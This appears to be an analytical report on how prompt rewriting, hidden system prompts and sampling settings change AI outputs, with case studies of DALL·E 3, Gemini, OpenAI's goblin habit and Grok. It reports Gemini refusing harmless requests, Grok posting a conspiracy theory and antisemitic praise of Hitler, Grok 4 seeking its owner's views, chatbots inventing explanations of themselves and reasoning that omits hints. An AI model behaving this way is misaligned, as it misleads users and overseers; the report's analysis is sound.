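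The revised prompt also doesn't explain why the rewriter chose its words. The rewriter is a language model with a system prompt, so either the model or the system prompt could be the cause. If GPT-4 describes most doctors as female, it may be following OpenAI's instructions, or it may tend to do so anyway. To find out, a researcher would have to run the same model with and without those instructions.

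The researcher also cannot observe what the image model would do with the original prompt if every prompt goes through the rewriter. Resubmitting a revised prompt does not solve this, because the platform may rewrite it again. The field containing the revised prompt is also the provider's own report, and it covers only text. For example, the special flag that steered DALL·E 3 away from sexually suggestive images was not part of the prompt's wording.

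### AlgorithmWatch's election study

In spring 2024, AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates automated systems, tested how image generators depicted German candidates in the coming European election. Nicolas Kayser-Bril, its head of journalism, reported the results in *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases*, which describes 8,700 images from Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and DALL·E 3. The prompts inserted the candidates' names into four gender-neutral templates, such as "X gives a speech to a crowd", in English and German.

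DALL·E's API returned the rewritten prompts. A German sentence about Hannah Neumann giving a speech became an English one about "a blonde female politician". The rewriter had removed her name and added her gender, hair colour and occupation, so the image model could not have inferred any of these from the name in this case. Someone who had only the pictures might have attributed the blonde hair to an association with German names in the image model. The rewritten text does not show whether the rewriter knew what Neumann looks like or guessed from her name.

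In a second example, the prompt "Alexandra Geese is having dinner with staff" became a prompt about an influential European female politician. A dinner with staff doesn't suggest a politician the way a speech to a crowd might, so the rewriter must have got the occupation from the name. Kayser-Bril takes this as a sign that DALL·E gets information from unspecified online sources. That is possible, but a language model that had learned who Geese is from its training data could have produced the same revised prompt.

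The rewriter expanded the dinner prompt for another candidate, Martin Häusling, into a long scene in which he was a middle-aged Caucasian man seated with a Middle-Eastern woman, a Hispanic man, a Black woman and a South Asian man. The original prompt had mentioned only "staff". This fits OpenAI's statement that the rewriting adds attributes to people the user hasn't described. A viewer could easily have attributed the group's diversity to the image model.

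Kayser-Bril found that all three generators consistently showed female politicians as young, white and thin, while the men were often in their fifties and bearded. DALL·E's pictures seemed much more stereotyped than the others. He chose not to count these traits because judging a person's age, gender or race from a picture is unreliable. For DALL·E, he could have counted words in the revised prompts instead. If the rewriter rarely called the women young but the pictures still showed young women, their youth would have come from a later stage.

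The article's full title adds that the companies make the biases worse. The study cannot show that rewriting does this, because it did not test prompts with rewriting turned off. Kayser-Bril suggests that the other generators may use similar methods, but he had no revised prompts from them. DALL·E's regular interface did not display revised prompts either, so his examples come from the API and might not match how ordinary users' prompts were rewritten.

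### Gemini's historical pictures

In February 2024, users of Google's Gemini app posted historically inaccurate pictures of people that the app had generated. Requests for German soldiers of 1943, for instance, produced Black and Asian people in uniform. Google stopped the app from generating pictures of people. Soon afterwards, Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, wrote that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had failed to allow for cases that clearly should not show one. He added that the model had become far more cautious than intended and had refused some harmless requests.

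Many outsiders thought Google had been adding words to prompts. Users circulated screenshots of Gemini responses that seemed to reproduce hidden instructions to specify different genders and ethnicities. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told *The Washington Post* that Google might have been adding such terms behind the scenes. She also suggested that Google might have generated more pictures than it displayed and put those of people with darker skin first.

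Google's explanation confirms that the diversity was deliberate and that the company had not limited it properly, but it does not identify which stage of the system produced it. In machine learning, "tuning" usually means further training, which changes the weights, but companies also use the word for changes to instructions. OpenAI wrote that it had "tuned" ChatGPT's rewriting of prompts when it had edited a system prompt. Raghavan's account would therefore fit a retrained image model, a rewriter with badly written instructions, or both.

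The pictures fit all of these and Mitchell's second mechanism. A system can produce an Asian woman in uniform by rewriting "a German soldier in 1943" to request one, or by drawing ten soldiers and displaying the most varied four. The screenshots support the rewriting theory, but a chatbot can make up instructions it never received. Rewriting is probably the most popular explanation because OpenAI was known to do it. I consider it likely, but it is unconfirmed.

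In principle, a researcher could have tested this directly by sending the same historical prompts to Imagen 2, the image model on which Google had built the feature, without going through the Gemini app. If Imagen 2 had drawn only White soldiers, the cause would have been somewhere in the app. But the comparison required both systems as they were that month, and the pause made the app's feature unavailable.

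### An experiment with the rewriter

*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2026) contains the most careful measurement of a rewriter's effect. It includes the online experiment that The Decoder reported on and a second one with a different result.

In December 2023, the researchers recruited 2,059 people and gave each one of 15 target pictures to reproduce. Participants had 25 minutes and had to submit at least ten prompts. They earned $4, and those whose best picture ranked in the top fifth earned another $8. After excluding people who did not finish or who repeatedly submitted the same prompt, the researchers kept 1,893 participants and 18,560 prompts.

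The researchers randomly assigned each participant, without telling them, to one of three systems: DALL·E 2, DALL·E 3 with its usual prompt rewriting by GPT-4, or DALL·E 3 with a hidden instruction before each prompt for GPT-4 not to change the wording. None of the systems had any memory of earlier prompts.

The researchers scored each picture using CLIP, a network that converts images into lists of numbers so that similar images get similar lists. They measured how close each picture's list was to the target's, and averaged the scores of ten pictures per prompt to reduce the effect of chance. DALL·E 3 with the hidden sentence scored 0.0164 higher than DALL·E 2 (95% confidence interval 0.0104 to 0.0224), a modest gain of about 0.19 standard deviations.

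The image model was not the only thing that differed between these groups. People with DALL·E 3 also wrote prompts that were 24% longer, apparently because they noticed that it could use the detail. To separate the two causes, the researchers later ran each group's prompts on both models. They ran the original combinations again too, in case the services had changed in the meantime. Relative to DALL·E 2 with its own users' prompts, the scores changed as follows:

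| | Prompts written for DALL·E 2 | Prompts written for DALL·E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Run on DALL·E 2 | 0 | +0.0020 |
| Run on DALL·E 3 | +0.0084 | +0.0164 |

Old prompts on the new model achieved about half of the gain, so Jahani and colleagues credit 51% to the model and 48% to the users' better prompts. They estimated the parts separately, so the shares do not add up to 100%. The split also depends on the order of the changes. If the prompts change first, they add only 0.0020, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the model then adds about 0.0144, or 88% of the total. This is the kind of interaction described earlier, since the longer prompts help only if the model can use them. The 51% is the right figure for a company that wants to know what an upgrade will achieve if its staff keep their old prompts.

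With the usual rewriting, DALL·E 3 beat DALL·E 2 by only 0.0069, so rewriting removed 58% of the gain (95% confidence interval 40% to 76%). The researchers read the revised prompts and found that GPT-4 had often added details or changed the meaning. Such changes might help someone with a vague idea, but these participants were trying to copy a particular picture.

The hidden sentence reduced the rewriting but did not stop it. In the preprint of the same title, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) report that GPT-4 still changed 59% of the prompts it had been told to use "AS IS". On a scale where 100 means identical wording, the prompts scored 77 on average with the hidden sentence and 44 without it. The experiment therefore compared heavy rewriting with lighter rewriting. Removing the rewriting entirely might have made a larger difference, but nobody could test that at the time. The 51%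 credited to the model also includes any effect the lighter rewriting had on the old prompts.

The 58% may also combine two effects. Rewriting could have made individual prompts worse, and could also have kept participants from learning as much from their attempts, because the pictures they saw did not come from the words they had typed. Running the third group's prompts again with the usual rewriting would have isolated the first effect, but the researchers replayed prompts only between DALL·E 2 and the version with the hidden sentence.

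The second experiment took place in summer 2025, with 1,857 participants and 18,425 prompts. It used the same three systems, but this time people designed a logo for an imaginary organisation, such as a family brewery in Vermont. There was no target to copy, so a language model, GPT-4.1 nano, judged which of two logos better met the brief. It made nearly 21 million comparisons, and the researchers converted the wins and losses into scores.

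DALL·E 3 produced better logos than DALL·E 2, by about 0.57 standard deviations. The old prompts produced 93% of that gain when run on the new model, and the contribution from better prompts was indistinguishable from zero. It makes little difference whether the model change or the prompt change is counted first, because the newer prompts did not help DALL·E 2 either. Prompt rewriting increased the gain by 3.2%, with a confidence interval from −5.6% to 12.1%, so the experiment found no clear effect.

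The scores for the logos are less reliable than those for the copied pictures. The researchers asked people to judge about 19,000 pairs, but the judges disagreed too much for their verdicts to serve as a standard. GPT-4.1 nano may also be biased, possibly in favour of the embellishments that GPT-4 tends to add. Still, rewriting made DALL·E 3 worse when people wanted an exact copy and had no detectable effect when they wanted an attractive logo. Together, the two experiments don't support the general claim that rewriting makes DALL·E 3 worse.

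### Controls for developers

Jahani and colleagues had to include instructions in their prompts to leave the wording unchanged, because DALL·E 3 had no setting to turn rewriting off. OpenAI's revised-prompt field lets researchers read the rewritten prompt but not prevent the rewriting, while Google Cloud and xAI let developers avoid it.

Being able to turn rewriting off allows a better experiment than seeing the revised prompt does. A researcher can send each prompt many times with rewriting on and many times with it off, alternating between the two so that an update affects both equally. The difference between the results is the rewriter's effect on the product's output. The results with rewriting off are the most direct evidence available of how the image model responds to the user's own words, although the provider's filters may still remove some images.

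The two kinds of access are most useful together. For example, if turning the rewriter off reduces the share of female doctors from 60% to 20%, researchers can read the revised prompts to see whether the rewriter asked for women directly or added other details that incidentally led the generator to produce more women. For Imagen, researchers can do both only with short prompts, because Google Cloud does not return the rewritten text for longer ones.

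### What a bias audit may claim

Abdel Magid and colleagues define an audit as an estimate of the distribution of images that a model produces for a given prompt, and they note that their method also works for closed models reached through an API. But if the service rewrites prompts, the estimate describes the combined behaviour of the rewriter and the image model.

In a pilot study that illustrates the problem, *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025) generated pictures of five occupations with five systems, including DALL·E 3 and Google's Imagen 4.0. They made ten pictures per prompt, using a neutral prompt such as "A CEO in an office" and a second version that asked for diversity. They left the closed services at their default settings and presented the results as differences between models.

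For the neutral prompts, DALL·E 3 drew people whom the annotators classified as Asian in about 42 of 50 pictures. OpenAI had reported in 2023 that the image model by default tended to draw people who looked White. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large. The rewriter may have specified Asian people in most of the prompts, the image model may have changed, or the two groups of annotators may have defined the categories differently. DALL·E 3's API returned a revised prompt with each picture, so reading those 50 short texts would have tested the first explanation.

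The same problem arises when the prompt asks for diversity, which raised the share of women in DALL·E 3's pictures of CEOs from 70% to 100%. Raza and colleagues describe such swings as overcorrection by the models. But the rewriter would have received the request first. If it changed "diverse" to "female" in all ten prompts, the image model could have produced ten women just by following them. Ten pictures is also a very small sample. If seven show women, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 35% to 93%.

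An auditor who has only the pictures can still report how often the service depicted women under the recorded conditions. That rate is enough to compare two services for a buyer or to hold a provider to a promise about its product. As with Products A and B, it doesn't establish whether the image model itself is biased or fair.

If the revised prompts are available, the auditor can also report how often the rewriter specified gender or ethnicity and how closely the pictures matched those prompts. If rewriting is off, the auditor can make a claim about the image model itself, as long as they state the version and settings and allow for any filters. The auditor should always publish any revised prompts with the pictures. Other researchers can then run the same prompts on an image model they control, even after the provider has changed the rewriter or closed the service.

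## Hidden instructions in chatbots

Unlike an image generator that rewrites prompts, a chatbot usually passes the user's message to the model word for word. But the platform adds other text around the message, and this text can change the answer as much as rewriting a prompt can change a picture.

### One sequence of text

A language model receives its input as a single sequence of tokens, with no separate channel for instructions. The platform puts the system prompt first, then the conversation so far and the latest message, and marks where each part begins. The model gives the system prompt priority because its developer trained it to, but it does so imperfectly. Neumann and colleagues note that models often fail to follow complicated instructions, particularly in long conversations.

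A personality setting adds prewritten text to the hidden instructions. Until March 2026, ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the system prompt for this setting described the model as an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". The platform also adds facts from stored memory as text. Neither changes the model's weights, but two users of the same checkpoint can get quite different answers to the same question.

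The hidden text is often much longer than the question. Ásgeir Thor Johnson, a hobbyist in Iceland, has collected the system prompts of popular chatbots. They range from 2,300 to 27,000 words, according to *«Οδηγίες συστήματος»* on the Greek news site in.gr. Even with the shortest prompt, a 20-word question would make up less than 1% of the input.

One sentence in a chatbot's hidden instructions can have a large effect, because the platform adds it to every request, including many its author never considered. Each token the model generates also depends on everything before it, so an instruction about tone can affect which facts an answer includes. The model continues the text in a way its training has made likely, rather than executing instructions as a computer executes code, and in the training data a blunt tone may often accompany extreme opinions. One expert made a similar point to NPR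 in *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), saying that language models do not precisely understand their system prompts and are still predicting the next word.

### Moving a fact about the user

In *Position is Power*, Neumann and colleagues tested whether models respond differently depending on which part of the input contains a fact about the user. They tested six commercial models with 50 descriptions of people, such as "Christian" or "socialist". In one condition, the system prompt stated whom the model was talking to. In another, the system prompt was just "You are a helpful assistant" and the user's message began with, for example, "I am a socialist." A control condition left the fact out, and two more conditions only hinted at it through the person's likes, habits and values. They set the temperature to 0 to keep random variation small.

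In the first experiment, each model wrote 200 words about each of the 50 groups for each of the 50 audiences, which makes 2,500 descriptions per condition. A separate language model scored how negative each description was, on a scale from 0 to 1. For each group described, the researchers subtracted the lowest score given to any audience from the highest, and then averaged the results over all 50 groups. A model that described each group in the same way to everybody would score 0. The table shows how much larger this average was when the system prompt stated the identity than when the user did:

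| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o) | −0.003 | 0.127 |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.227 | 0.335 |
| Google (Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 0.062 | 0.197 |

The researchers write that system prompts produced more bias in every model, but the difference for GPT-4o mini was practically zero. The effect was larger in each company's larger model. When the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that centrists in reality "serve to maintain the status quo". When the user said this instead, it described centrists neutrally, as people who draw on ideas from both left and right. The measure of bias depends on the two most extreme of 50 audiences, so a single odd description can raise it considerably.

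In the second experiment, the models ranked four cases by priority in each of 40 scenarios, such as an organ transplant. The researchers compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. In the transplant example, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the cases A, B, C, D when the user's message stated that the user was Black, and A, C, B, D when the system prompt did. One of the six pairs of cases switched order, so τ is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67. The second answer also imitated Black American speech. For every model except Claude 3.5 Haiku, the rankings moved further from the control condition when the identity was stated in the system prompt than when it was stated in the user's message. With the hints, however, the opposite was true for the larger models.

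The study does not isolate the effect of position, because the wording differed too. The system prompt also told the model to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity", which the user's message did not. That instruction alone might explain why the model adopted a socialist's view of centrists. Testing both wordings in both positions would have separated the two causes. The comparison is still realistic, since companies write instructions about users, while users just describe themselves. It shows that an auditor who types "I am a socialist" into the chat has not tested what happens when a company puts that fact into its system prompt.

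### The goblin instruction

In April 2026, people noticed an odd rule in the instructions for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running on GPT-5.5. The instructions, which OpenAI had posted on the code-sharing site GitHub, twice forbade any talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Gizmodo's *'Never Talk About Goblins'* could not establish the reason. It discussed whether the words might be there to help detect attacks on the prompt, but suggested that random words would have suited that purpose better.

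There was already some evidence that the rule was meant to correct an existing habit. A Google employee posted what appeared to be messages from his own agents, which ran on GPT-5.5 in a program other than Codex. At least one agent had used the word "goblin" several times in a day. That program would not normally include Codex's instructions, so they were unlikely to be the cause. An OpenAI employee replied that this was "one of the reasons" for the rule.

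OpenAI then published its own investigation. It had first noticed the habit in November 2025, when use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and "gremlin" by 52%. Mentions of the creatures became more common still with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked at where they appeared. The Nerdy personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Per response, it used the word about 78 times as often as the rest of ChatGPT.

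This suggested that the platform was the cause. The Nerdy system prompt called for playful language and for the world's strangeness to be "acknowledged, analyzed, and enjoyed", so it could plausibly have produced the goblin mentions by itself. But users chose the setting, and people who want a nerdy chatbot may also ask more about fantasy games. A third of the mentions came from responses without the Nerdy prompt. Goblins had also become more common from one model to the next, which an unchanged prompt could not explain on its own.

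OpenAI therefore examined the training. One of the scores it used to reward answers was meant to encourage the Nerdy personality. OpenAI compared answers to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, this score tended to be higher for the answers with those words. If the words had made no difference to the score, the figure would probably have been closer to half. OpenAI does not give the number of datasets or the size of the difference, so the figure shows that the bias was widespread but not how strong it was.

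The Nerdy score applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, so OpenAI still had to explain the goblins in other conversations. The company tracked how often the model mentioned goblins and gremlins during training, with and without the prompt, and found that the two rates grew by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions with the prompt had tripled from 1% to 3% of answers, mentions without it might have tripled from 0.01% to 0.03%. The prompt could not have caused the growth in samples that did not contain it, so that growth must have come from changes in the weights, which means the model had learned the habit.

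The evidence about which part of the training taught the habit is weaker. Both sets of samples came from the same training process, so some other part of it could have raised both rates together. Training a second model without the Nerdy score would have tested this directly, but OpenAI does not report doing so. OpenAI writes that the evidence "suggests" the habit spread from the Nerdy training. It also describes a feedback loop that could have reinforced the habit. Once the model used the word more often, some of its answers became examples for later training, which made the word still more likely. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many that contained the two words.

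Later events support the view that the prompt and the weights both contributed. After OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned the creatures less often. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality in public use, but it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did even without that prompt. Its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause, so the company added the rule to Codex as a stopgap.

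This is OpenAI's own account, and nobody outside the company can check its traffic figures, scores or training data. But OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the goblin rule, so anyone with access could measure how well the rule works by giving GPT-5.5 the same tasks with and without it and counting the mentions of goblins. This test would not explain why the model mentions goblins when the rule is absent.

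### Grok's replies about South Africa

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Users of Musk's social network X can tag it in a post and get a public reply. On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a baseless claim about the killing of white farmers, in replies on unrelated subjects such as baseball. The behaviour ended within hours.

Before xAI commented, two computer scientists gave their opinions to 404 Media for *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?*. Matthew Guzdial of the University of Alberta thought xAI was adding text about South Africa before users' prompts. He argued that changing the weights would have affected only relevant questions and taken much longer. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech also pointed to the system prompt but left other possibilities open, such as further training on a small set of examples, which could have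 made the model apply a new pattern too widely. He also recalled that in 2024 Anthropic had altered a version of Claude so that it kept mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge in answers to unrelated questions.

The bridge example weakens Guzdial's first argument, because Anthropic produced that fixation by intervening inside the network. His argument from speed is stronger but not conclusive. xAI could not have retrained Grok and undone the retraining in one day, but it could have switched to a checkpoint prepared earlier and then switched back.

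Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, had another theory, described in Landymore's *Grok AI Claims Elon Musk Told It to Go on Lunatic Rants*. Several of Grok's replies referred to a "Post Analysis". Fraser suspected that a separate model wrote this analysis of each post and that xAI had given the instruction to that model. Grok's own system prompt would then have contained nothing unusual, and the text about South Africa would have reached Grok as part of its input.

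xAI's statement came on the evening of 15 May. According to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI says unauthorized modification made Grok spout white genocide*, the company wrote that someone had changed the prompt of the "Grok response bot" on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time the day before, without authorisation. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". This matches the theory that most outsiders favoured. If "response bot" means the model that writes the replies, it contradicts Fraser's version. But the company did not quote the added text or name the person, so outsiders could not test whether those words would have produced those replies.

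That week, Grok also cast doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests that an instruction to distrust "mainstream narratives" might also have affected its answers on this subject. That would show how wide the effects of a small change can be, but xAI did not clarify whether the instruction and the answers were connected.

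### Grok's antisemitic posts

In early July, xAI added instructions to Grok's published system prompt to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. Users soon complained that Grok had moved to the right. Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a nonprofit that explains AI capabilities and risks, attributed the shift to the new instructions, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*.

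On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Many people blamed the line about political incorrectness, which was public and had appeared only days before. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) quotes Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute as saying that a single sentence can fundamentally change a chatbot's responses and that turning up political incorrectness produces a lot of it.

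A few days later xAI gave a different explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes. xAI said that an update to code "upstream" of the bot had brought back old instructions at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, and that these stayed active for 16 hours. It said it had run ablations, removing parts of the instructions and observing what changed, and it blamed three lines. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The other two were instructions to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human and be engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to continue in the same tone when a thread was full of hate speech.

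If xAI is right, outsiders blamed the correct layer but the wrong sentence. The mistake was easy to make because the sentence they blamed was public and resembles the first of the three that xAI blamed. Outsiders could not have tested the old instructions without knowing they were active. xAI also did not publish any numbers from its ablations, such as how often Grok produced hateful replies with and without each line.

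xAI also stated that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", as quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). Musk gave a rather different impression on 12 July. In a post reproduced in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025), he wrote that he had spent hours trying to fix Grok through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Both could be right, since the three lines might have had no such effect on a differently trained model.

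The published prompts did make it possible to test the political shift. *The New York Times* put 41 political questions to Grok through the API, using system prompts that xAI had published on different dates. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes the newspaper as saying that, by 11 July, the changes had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions and to the left on about a third, mostly on social issues. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that a version for businesses without these instructions gave much more neutral answers. This is much better evidence than striking screenshots, because the reporters deliberately changed the prompt and asked the same questions each time. It supports Hansen's explanation of the rightward shift but does not settle what caused the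 posts of 8 July.

### Grok 4's searches for Musk's views

xAI released Grok 4 the day after the antisemitic posts. Users soon noticed that, on some controversial questions, it searched for Musk's opinions before answering. The data scientist Jeremy Howard found that 54 of the 64 citations in one answer about Israel and Palestine concerned Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). It did not do this for every question. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* mentions that a question about the best type of mango produced no reference to him.

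The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Grok*, concluded that Grok 4 probably had no hidden instruction to consult Musk, although one had seemed the obvious explanation, especially after the events in May. The first time he asked Grok 4 whom it supported in the conflict, it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject. Grok 4 readily repeated its system prompt, which contained an instruction to find sources that represent all sides but did not mention Musk. It also repeated the instructions for its search tool, which did not mention him either.

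Willison's best guess was that Grok 4 often searched for Musk's opinion when asked for its own because it had information about its origins. Its input identified it as Grok 4, built by xAI, and it had presumably learned that Musk owns xAI. The result of a small wording change fits this guess. When Willison asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, Grok 4 ran five searches and produced a long comparison of both sides. But he ran this version only once, and answers vary. Another user who asked the original question saw Grok search for its own earlier statements instead of Musk's.

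On 15 July, xAI largely confirmed his guess. It wrote that when users asked what Grok thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions but that, as Grok 4 by xAI, it should find out what xAI or Musk had said. In response, xAI added a line to the system prompt telling Grok to base its answers on independent analysis, not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. As with the goblins, the remedy was an instruction from the platform, so stopping a behaviour with a new instruction is not evidence that an old instruction caused it.

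Even so, the system prompt may have played a part. It contained the line "You are Grok 4 built by xAI", and without that line the model might not have connected the question with Musk. xAI could have tested this by deleting the line and asking the same questions again. If the searches had stopped, that would have shown that the line was one of the causes, even though it was a harmless statement of fact that nobody wrote for that purpose.

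### What a published or leaked prompt proves

A published system prompt is good evidence that the provider uses that text for the named product and version at that date, but it does not prove that every request receives exactly that text. xAI promised in May to publish Grok's prompts, but by its own account, a code update in July reintroduced old instructions. A reader of the published file would presumably not have known that these instructions were active.

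Answers can also change while the prompt stays the same. In February 2025, Grok briefly had an instruction to ignore sources that accuse Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI removed it, but in tests that April, Grok no longer named the two men as major sources of disinformation on X. xAI maintained that the prompt was unchanged. The Decoder suspects other controls, such as further training, though different search results could also be the reason. The xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin replied "Good point" to a call for more openness about such controls.

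Even a genuine prompt does not show what caused a behaviour. The goblin rule was authentic, but a reader without OpenAI's explanation could have supposed that the word "goblins" in the rule had made the model mention them. To establish whether a line causes a behaviour, investigators have to remove that line and compare the results.

With a leaked prompt, they first have to establish that the text is real. The chatbot may have made it up, or combined real instructions with invented ones. Some system prompts also instruct the model to keep them confidential, which makes its answers about them even less reliable. There are several ways to check:

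- The provider may confirm the text. After users had got Grok to display the February instruction, Babuschkin acknowledged that an employee had made the change. Both Czopek and Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, report this.
- An official file may contain the same words. Johnson's collection includes the goblin rule, which also appears in OpenAI's file on GitHub. This supports that one line, though not the rest of the collection, and he might have taken the line from the file.
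- Different people may obtain the same long text from separate accounts. A model that was making it up would probably vary the wording. The check is weaker if the text is already online, where the chatbot could find it or could have learned it in training.
- The text may predict something that nobody has noticed yet. If a leaked prompt forbids an ordinary phrase, for example, a tester can count how often the chatbot uses it.

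The alleged prompt from May 2025 passes few of these tests. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci got Grok to produce what it presented as its exact instructions, telling it to accept "white genocide" as real and to reflect this view "even if the query is unrelated". The text matches the behaviour, but people were already discussing that behaviour on X. Landymore notes that in one conversation Grok cited users' posts and news reports as evidence that someone had tampered with it. Grok could therefore have made up instructions to fit the story, as Fraser believed it had. Tufekci herself warned that the text might be a hallucination. xAI's statement makes the gist of the prompt credible but does not confirm the wording.

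### When a chatbot explains itself

When people ask a chatbot why it gave a strange answer, its reply is another output of the same system, produced from the same kinds of input. The model cannot look up its training history or the provider's records of recent changes unless the platform supplies them. It can repeat an instruction from its input, but it can also produce a plausible explanation that is false.

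On the evening of 8 July, Grok described its antisemitic posts as an error "from an earlier model iteration". xAI later said the model was not the cause. After the company published that account, Grok began to attribute the posts to old code. Its explanation had improved, but probably only because xAI's had become available.

Many chatbots also display the reasoning that the model writes before it answers, or a summary of it. This reasoning can leave out what influenced the answer, although it seems more trustworthy because it comes first. Researchers at Anthropic measured this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of cases on average,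 and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Later models may do better or worse. The researchers read the full reasoning, and a summary on the screen could omit still more.

Grok 4's displayed reasoning listed a search for Musk's posts and its results. This is a record of what the system did, and other users could repeat the question and see similar searches. The display also gave a reason for the search, that Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence". The model wrote that reason, which may or may not be why the search happened. xAI's explanation may have the same weakness, since it also describes what the model "reasons", and the company did not disclose whether it had evidence beyond the model's own words.

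## Sampling settings and serving faults

Two products can send the same text to the same checkpoint and still answer differently. The platform decides how to sample an answer from the model's probabilities and runs the servers that compute those probabilities. Neither job involves hidden text that could leak or that a provider could publish, so investigators have to work from the answers or from the provider's account.

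### Temperature, top-k and top-p

For every token that could come next, a language model computes a score called a *logit*. The platform converts the logits u into probabilities p using the temperature T:

pᵢ = exp(uᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / T)

At T = 1, these are the model's own probabilities. A lower T widens the gaps between them, and a higher T narrows them. Division by zero is undefined, so "temperature 0" conventionally means always taking the token with the highest logit.

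Two other settings remove unlikely tokens altogether. Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen value. In both cases, the platform rescales the tokens in the kept set K so that they add up to 1:

qᵢ = pᵢ / Σⱼ∈K pⱼ for a token in K, and qᵢ = 0 for any other token

Suppose a chatbot has to answer "tea" or "coffee", and the model prefers tea by 60% to 40%.

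| Settings | Tea | Coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 2 | 55% | 45% |
| Temperature 1 | 60% | 40% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| Temperature 0.2 | 88% | 12% |
| Temperature 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.5 | 100% | 0% |

With a top-p of 0.5, tea alone reaches the threshold, so the platform drops coffee. A user who asked a thousand times would get tea every time and might conclude that the company had trained the model to promote tea, even though the model gives tea only a somewhat higher probability than coffee.

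The settings also interact. *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models* (Naseh, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) describes systems that apply the temperature before top-p. With a top-p of 0.65 and a temperature of 1, tea's 60% falls short of the threshold, so both answers remain possible and the split stays at 60/40. At a temperature of 0.5, tea rises to 69%, which meets the threshold by itself, so coffee is removed, although neither setting would remove it alone.

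### Why the temperature is hard to infer

When there are only two possible answers, their probabilities depend on the gap between their logits divided by the temperature. A gap of 0.8 at temperature 1 gives 69% tea, and so does a gap of 0.4 at temperature 0.5. The model's own split is 69/31 in the first case but only 60/40 in the second, where the platform's lower temperature has exaggerated it. Repeating the question any number of times cannot distinguish the two cases.

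Asking about other drinks doesn't help either. If one model's logits are all twice as large as another's, and its platform uses twice the temperature, the two products give each answer to every question with the same probability. To find the temperature, an investigator needs some outside knowledge of the logits or an API that lets them change the temperature.

Top-k and top-p leave a more distinctive trace, because they stop some plausible answers from ever appearing. Ippolito, Carlini and colleagues used this to work out the settings from outputs alone in *Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System* (2023). They wrote prompts that should make many different words about equally likely, such as a request for randomly chosen adverbs, and counted how many different words came back. If the platform uses top-k with k = 40, about 40 different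 words should eventually appear whether the prompt asks for nouns or adverbs. Under top-p, the count changes with the prompt, because a flatter distribution needs more words to reach the threshold.

On four open models whose settings they controlled, Ippolito and colleagues estimated k with an average error of 0.9 to 2.3, for values of k up to 500. To estimate top-p, they also needed to know roughly what probability the model gave each word, so that they could add up the probabilities of the words that appeared. They took these probabilities from another model, and the estimates got worse when that model differed much from the one under test.

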